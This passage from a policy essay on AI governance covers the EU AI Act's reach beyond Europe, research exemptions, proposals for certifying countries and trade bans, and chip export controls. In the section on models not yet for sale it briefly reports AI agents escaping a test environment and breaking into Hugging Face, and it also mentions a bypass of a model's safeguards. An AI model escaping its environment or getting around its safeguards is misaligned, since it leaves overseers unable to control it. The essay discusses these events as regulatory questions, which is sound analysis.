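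The figures in the table are invented, and real developers may have other reasons to refuse the same requests from everyone. A less careful version could damage the company's reputation or lead to lawsuits, and the developer would have to test it separately. Many business customers may also prefer a model that refuses dangerous requests, which would make c small or even negative.

A developer that delays a model's release in Europe does not need to make a second version. It loses European sales while it waits, and customers elsewhere get the model immediately, without any changes the developer later makes for Europe.

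Other duties cannot be split by market. A company that uses the same file of weights to serve customers on every continent cannot protect it from thieves for Europeans alone. If a test required by European law uncovers a dangerous ability, the company can use that finding everywhere, though it may choose to fix the problem only in Europe. Open weights are also hard to keep out of one market, because anyone can download them, including Europeans whom the licence excludes.

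Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of how these differences affect the AI Act. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and give full documentation only to its European customers, at little extra cost, but accepts that frontier models may be an exception if European rules require changes to the model. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, would become the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market. Iradukunda's argument is convincing for testing and security, but less so for refusals and filters, which a developer can vary more cheaply.

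### What researchers predicted

The main forecasts predate the Act's final text. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to offer some EU-compliant products outside the Union. They thought this most likely for certain "high-risk" uses, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which companies tend to build for one region. High-risk products were only an estimated 5–15% of the European AI market. The draft did not yet classify general-purpose models as high-risk, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought developers might adapt these models so that products built on them would meet European requirements. They also expected other governments to copy parts of the law.

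In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, Alex Engler predicted a smaller effect. He agreed that manufacturers would often follow the European rules for AI in physical products, because varying a production line is expensive. But he argued that software is far easier to vary, so a company that builds a separate hiring program for each country could follow the rules only in Europe. LinkedIn would find that harder, since its recommendations draw on a single worldwide network of users. Engler also expected most websites to tell all their visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice is very easy.

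The two forecasts are more similar than the words "likely" and "limited" make them sound. In both, the effect varies with the cost of keeping two versions, and they differ mainly on how often that cost would be high.

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) accepted that the Act would probably spread but doubted that this would be good for fundamental rights. They argued that the Act relies on methods from product-safety law, which calculate risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This calculation can miss harms that are hard to measure or that build up from many small intrusions. Governments that copied the Act would copy this weakness too, and the Union might then find it harder to agree on better protection in a treaty. Their argument is about the quality of the exported rule, so evidence that the Act had spread would not refute it.

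### What has happened so far

Much of what Siegmann, Anderljung and Engler predicted cannot yet be tested, because the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Most will apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. But the duty to tell users they are talking to a chatbot has applied since August 2026. Testing Engler's prediction would require comparing what visitors inside and outside Europe see, as Yu and colleagues did for website trackers.

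There is more evidence on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer, have signed the Code of Practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must prove its compliance another way.

Signing the code shows only that a company intends to comply in Europe. The code may have changed what signatories do elsewhere, but some of them already had similar policies. Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for testing their models for dangerous capabilities in 2023, and Google did so in May 2024, more than a year before the code appeared.

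Several AI products have reached Europe late for reasons other than the AI Act. Apple brought its main set of AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones the following spring, and blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delay. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming Llama models for images and text from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. Its main concern was data-protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training. European officials also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, a delay that followed American export controls. These cases show that developers can treat Europe separately, but not how often the AI Act will lead them to do so.

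An image generator's safeguards can vary by country. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. That month X said it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where this was illegal. Since 2 December the AI Act has also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A developer could comply by blocking such requests only from European users, though many may prefer to refuse them everywhere.

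The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined how 2,973 companies around the world describe their AI policies. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that only 13% of them had a formal framework for governing AI, and that 53% of these mentioned the AI Act. The Foundation found that 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the Union, and called this evidence of a Brussels effect. That 47% is about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample.

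The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the Union, and many of the American firms that cited it had a large European business. Hajdari writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but having headquarters elsewhere does not by itself exempt them. Citing a law is also weaker evidence of its influence than changing a product. Only 12.4% of all the companies studied had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions. The study shows that foreign companies are paying attention to the Act, but it does not measure whether their customers outside Europe are any safer.

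Other governments have so far adopted similar language on AI regulation, but most of it isn't binding. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, a sample that includes the Union but not the United States or China. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain practices and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and only the Union required model developers to carry out evaluations. Some of the similarity may come from shared international discussions instead of copying. Still, if the Act had already inspired strong laws on frontier models elsewhere, more of the provisions should be binding. The side effect that Almada and Radu fear has also had little chance to occur, at least for frontier models.

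### Models that are not for sale

A law that applies from the point of sale may not cover what a developer does before then. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission disagrees, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affects the Union's internal market. Punto Informatico reported a narrower position from another official, who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. They would become applicable, the official said, if a model left the test environment and affected the Union's market, as happened with Hugging Face.

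The Act's text mostly supports the lawmakers. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models before a company places them on the market, with no exception for accidents that affect the internal market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so an unplanned escape fits it poorly. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, also leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public guide to the Act, describes these activities as outside the law.

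The Commission has a better case if the model is already on the market. Stan identifies one of the models that broke into Hugging Face as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was selling Sol in Europe at the time of the test, the duty to assess and reduce its risks already applied. If a developer releases a model only after an escape, its duties begin at the release, and the AI Office could ask whether its risk assessment accounted for the escape. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, so the question may end up in court.

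A company can also use a model for its own work without selling it, for instance to write software or help develop the next model. Recital 97, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the Act, limits the research exemption to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A model that runs part of a company's business may therefore fall outside the exemption. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. But a recital cannot create a duty on its own, and Article 2 still requires a connection to the Union. That connection would be hard to find if an American company used an unreleased model only on its own servers in the United States.

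This gap matters because a model can do serious harm before anyone buys it. Its agents can escape, as they did in July, and thieves can steal its weights. The company can also use it to develop more powerful models faster than outsiders can assess them. A strict rule at the point of sale might lengthen the time before release, since a developer that finds release too expensive can keep using the model internally.

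SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must include it in their plans for catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their assessments. The duty applies to the company rather than to each model it sells, so a developer cannot avoid it by holding one model back. The EU could adopt a similar rule for any company that sells at least one general-purpose model in Europe. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow their own plans, and it sets no minimum level of safety for models they use only internally.

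## Trade measures for AI: certified countries, chips and model exports

A developer that sells nothing in a regulated market has little reason to follow that market's rules. Governments could still put pressure on the country where it works by refusing to import what that country makes with AI or to sell that country chips. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed both measures in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023).

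### Certifying countries

One proposal would begin by creating an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for civilian AI. It would certify countries instead of companies, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign regulators instead of airlines. To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. A small country could ask the organization to inspect its companies, but would have to punish offenders itself.

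Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model that takes more than about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. It would also need a company licence, which would depend partly on how well it protected its systems. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need the third kind, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. These licences would cover models that their developers never sell, which a rule at the point of sale would not.

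Access to trade would give the certificate its value. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries. After some lead time, a country would have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate.

This last condition is meant to stop members from quietly trading with outsiders while others maintain the ban. In the ten-country example, with nine members and one outsider, a member that resumes trade with the outsider gains 1, but if it loses its certificate for doing so, it loses its trade with the other eight members.

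But the other members would then have to give up trade with the offender. They might do that to a small country but hesitate if the offender were the United States. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement. They also suggest that the organisation might reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Those seats might persuade these countries to join, but would also help them avoid a bad rating.

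Leading countries would also worry about their companies' secrets. Under the proposal, national regulators would inspect developers, so international staff would learn less about how the best models work. But the organisation would still need some of that knowledge to write good standards. For example, it would have to lower the threshold of 10²⁴ operations as algorithms achieved more with each operation.

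Trager and colleagues cite two trends as evidence that such a system is feasible. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in passengers, though better aircraft must explain much of that. Compliance with the international standards against money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering itself fell.

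### Whether trade law would allow the bans

Trager and colleagues argue that at first sight the bans are compatible with trade law, if trade law covers AI at all. They rely first on the exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health. The agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours rules that follow international standards, which the new organisation could supply.

A WTO panel would decide whether a ban is necessary by considering how important its goal is, how much the ban contributes to that goal, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass this test if they effectively reduced the risks from AI. That condition is demanding, because a ban that customs officers cannot enforce contributes little to safety.

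Certifying countries would also shut out careful developers in uncertified countries. The United States lost the first shrimp case partly because of a similar rule, which barred shrimp caught with the right device if the exporting country had no certificate. Members could instead accept AI from any company that passed an equivalent inspection, much as the ozone treaty exempts non-parties that meet its limits, but the company's government would then have less reason to join.

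Trager and colleagues also rely on the exceptions for "essential security interests". These are narrower than they sound, and for goods they mostly cover nuclear materials, military supplies, and action taken during a war or other emergency in international relations. WTO panels have insisted on checking whether such an emergency exists, and in 2022 one rejected the United States' security defence of its steel tariffs.

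### Goods made with AI

A customs officer could identify a device that contains an AI model, such as a self-driving car, but most goods that AI helps to make contain no AI. If a drug company uses an uncertified model to choose a molecule, the pills are the same as if a chemist had found the molecule unaided. The ozone treaty's members faced a similar problem with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and decided that restricting them was not feasible.

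The alternative to testing the product is to trace it. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies wood this way. Auditors check each company that handles the wood, and certified wood passes only between certified companies. Doing the same for AI would require every supplier to record which models its staff used and for what, and every model developer to prove where it trained its model. Auditors would have to check both sets of records. They would also need to know which earlier models each model was built from, because a company in a certified country can download uncertified weights and train them further.

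Trager and colleagues point to techniques for marking digital files and detecting changes to them. A mark can help an honest supplier prove where a file came from, but it is much less useful against a dishonest one, because an engineer can redraw a design from a screen. Long supply chains make the problem worse. If a car has parts from 200 suppliers and each supplier has a 2% chance of submitting a false record, the chance that at least one record is false is about 98%.

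Members could instead presume that all goods from an uncertified country involved uncertified AI unless the exporter proved otherwise. As office workers and programmers everywhere come to use AI, this rule would effectively ban nearly all trade with the country. Barrett's objection to a climate ban would then apply, because the ban would hurt members too much for the threat to be believable. To treat foreign and domestic goods equally, members would also have to stop their own firms from using uncertified models, including free ones that many companies may already rely on.

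Even perfect tracing would do little to protect the importing country directly, because the pills are harmless and the model that might help someone design a pathogen would still be running abroad. The ban would be useful mainly as pressure on the other government, and it could serve that purpose without covering everything. A ban on AI services and on devices that contain AI would be far easier to enforce, but it would put little pressure on a country that exports neither.

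### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A hosted model runs on its owner's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. To exclude one, a government can order the company to refuse local customers, and can tell banks, app stores and internet providers to cut the company off if it doesn't comply. The government can also fine local businesses that use the service. Some individuals would get around the block by disguising their location, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to build its systems on a service it has to use secretly.

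A government cannot block an open-weight model by cutting off its developer, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without further contact with the company. It could forbid data centres to host uncertified models and businesses to use them, and large firms would probably obey. Criminals would not, and they are among the main users that a rule against helping people make weapons is meant to stop. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so an import ban would keep out a dangerous ability for a short time at most.

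### Why chips are a stronger lever

Chips are physical goods that a government can count, license and stop at a border. They also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few governments can therefore affect AI development almost everywhere.

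Refusing to sell chips can also be a more credible threat than refusing to buy goods. When chipmakers can sell everything they produce, they lose little by withholding chips from one country, because they can sell them in another. This advantage disappears if supply catches up with demand.

The threat works slowly, however, because a country keeps the chips it already has. A country that expects to be cut off also has good reason to develop its own chips, as China is doing, with Huawei as its leading designer. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which a few countries dominate chipmaking, and could build controls into the hardware, is getting shorter.

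### Smuggling and renting

Smuggling is profitable when the price gap is larger than the transport cost plus the expected loss from being caught. An advanced AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars and weighs at most a few kilograms, so the transport cost is tiny by comparison. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, much as CFC smugglers relabelled new gas as recycled.

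Nobody knows how many chips reach China this way. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most were as powerful as an H100, 140,000 chips would have more computing power in total than the first Colossus data centre, though they were probably spread among many buyers. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

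Renting chips was simpler than smuggling them and appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as the United States tightened its limits on China. Chinese companies then rented time on chips in those countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He compared this with Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. His figure is an estimate rather than a count of chips, but it suggests that renting may have mattered more than smuggling.

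### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. It sets a limit for companies from China and other restricted countries of 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation.

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to carry out the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, and about 39 days to reach Trager and colleagues' threshold of 10²⁴. The American limit therefore makes frontier training impractical without a licence but leaves room for smaller models.

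A company cannot avoid the limit by dividing its work among connected sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share work. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it applies to customers who train models on behalf of restricted companies. But a company could still rent smaller amounts of capacity from several unconnected operators, and each operator might find this difficult to notice.

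Chip sellers must do much of the checking. They have to find out who owns a data centre's customers and keep records. According to Katten, if the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site shows its customers.

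The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception. The Commerce Department has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. This trade threat against third countries closely resembles the one Trager and colleagues propose. Malaysia had already begun to tighten its own checks. Shortly before the American rule came out, its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

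### What the American controls are for

A country cannot earn access to American chips by adopting rules on AI safety. The closest the United States has come to certifying countries was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement, with 18 countries in a favoured first tier and limits on the chips many others could receive. Some data-centre operators could qualify for easier access by meeting security conditions. But the United States decided which countries went in each tier, and the favoured countries were its allies. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

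The United States has also loosened its chip export policy when the government's priorities changed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain advanced chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). China did not have to adopt any AI safety standard in return.

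The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Holland & Knight. The government had never enforced that control, but it had found another way to restrict particular models.

### When the government cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered its own foreign employees. The company turned both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

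The order came within days of the models' release. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, but it believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to limit the model's use for tasks such as finding software flaws.

Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed and access to Fable 5 would return worldwide. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. The company also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a bypass is.

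The episode is good evidence that a government with authority over a company can withdraw its hosted model from the whole world almost at once. But the method is crude, because Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality and so blocked Americans along with foreigners. The order also could not have recalled a model whose weights had already been published.

A concern about safeguards prompted the order, so it was closer to a safety measure than the chip limits are. But it restricted who could use the models. If Anthropic had been able to separate American users from others, Americans could have kept using the models with the same weakness. Anthropic hoped its work with the government might offer a "template for effective global coordination". For now, other countries have no say in what American officials test for or when they restrict access.

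### China's limits on exporting AI

China added the technology behind personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports in August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include its recommendation algorithm in a sale. The export ban that followed the Manus case in 2026 goes further and covers frontier models and source code.

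China restricts technology, companies and founders from leaving the country, while the United States mainly limits China's access to chips and computing power. Neither government offers to lift its limits for a country that tests its models well. Both have the licensing offices and legal powers that a safety club would need, but their officials have experience in judging rivals and military uses, not the competence of foreign regulators.

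### Checking a rule on training

A club that sets rules for training would need to know where the large clusters are, what they are running and how many operations each training run uses. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms that might help and found that the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on companies to report their own figures.

Some evidence is available now. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. These records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and if a customer splits a training run among several providers, none of them sees all of it. Electricity use and heat can reveal a large data centre from outside, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the weather.

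Software can try to distinguish AI training from other jobs by patterns in how the chips work. In one set of tests it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody was trying to evade detection. Even with that accuracy, inspectors would mostly be investigating false alarms if training runs were rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs.

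A meter inside each chip could count operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. A club that started now could not rely on them until about the middle of 2032. Ansari judges that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least ready. He argues that they need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering.

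A meter would not show whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities or kept its weights safe. To find out, a regulator would still need to examine the model and the developer's records, or trust another country's regulator to do so.

### Who could form a club

In the ten-country example, a country benefits from joining only once enough others have joined, and one large holdout can keep membership below that threshold. In AI, the United States and China could each be such a holdout, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. The United States also has the most influence over the supply of chips.

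If the United States joined without China, the club could offer its members chips and deny them to outsiders. But the United States already limits China's access to chips, so the club's threat to withhold them would carry less weight. Beijing might also see the safety standard as those same limits under another name, unless it could get the chips by meeting the standard. To make that offer, an American president would have to lift a restriction that exists for military reasons, which looks unlikely.

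If a club of middle powers, meaning sizeable economies without a leading developer, excluded American models, its own businesses would lose some of the best tools available. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in theory withhold products that American AI companies cannot do without. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML contain American technology, which gives Washington some control over where they go. Few middle powers have binding rules for frontier models that they could ask others to match.

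Countries might find it easier to begin with monitoring, because they can share information about AI development without first agreeing on whom to punish for it. There is a Finnish–Norwegian initiative for a monitoring body, which could build trust in a common standard before anyone attached a trade ban to it. The body would have no power to inspect data centres in countries that stayed outside, so it would depend heavily on what the United States and China chose to disclose.

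Trager and colleagues also consider starting with a club of aligned countries that keeps stricter standards than the rest of the world. Its members could agree faster and would be more willing to share sensitive information. But other countries might not see the standards as legitimate, and so might not follow them.

Large outsiders could also retaliate. The United States has already threatened tariffs over European digital rules, and it could respond the same way to a ban on uncertified American models. A threat to withhold one essential input is also much weaker against a country that controls another, as China showed in October 2025. Shortly after the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments then suspended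 both measures for a year.

Rewards could make a club easier to start. The ozone treaty brought in India and China partly by paying for their compliance. An AI club could offer guaranteed supplies of chips, access to the best models and help setting up a regulator. That might be enough to attract countries that want to use AI but have no frontier developer to protect. The United States and China would gain much less, since each has its own models and neither wants to depend on the other for chips.
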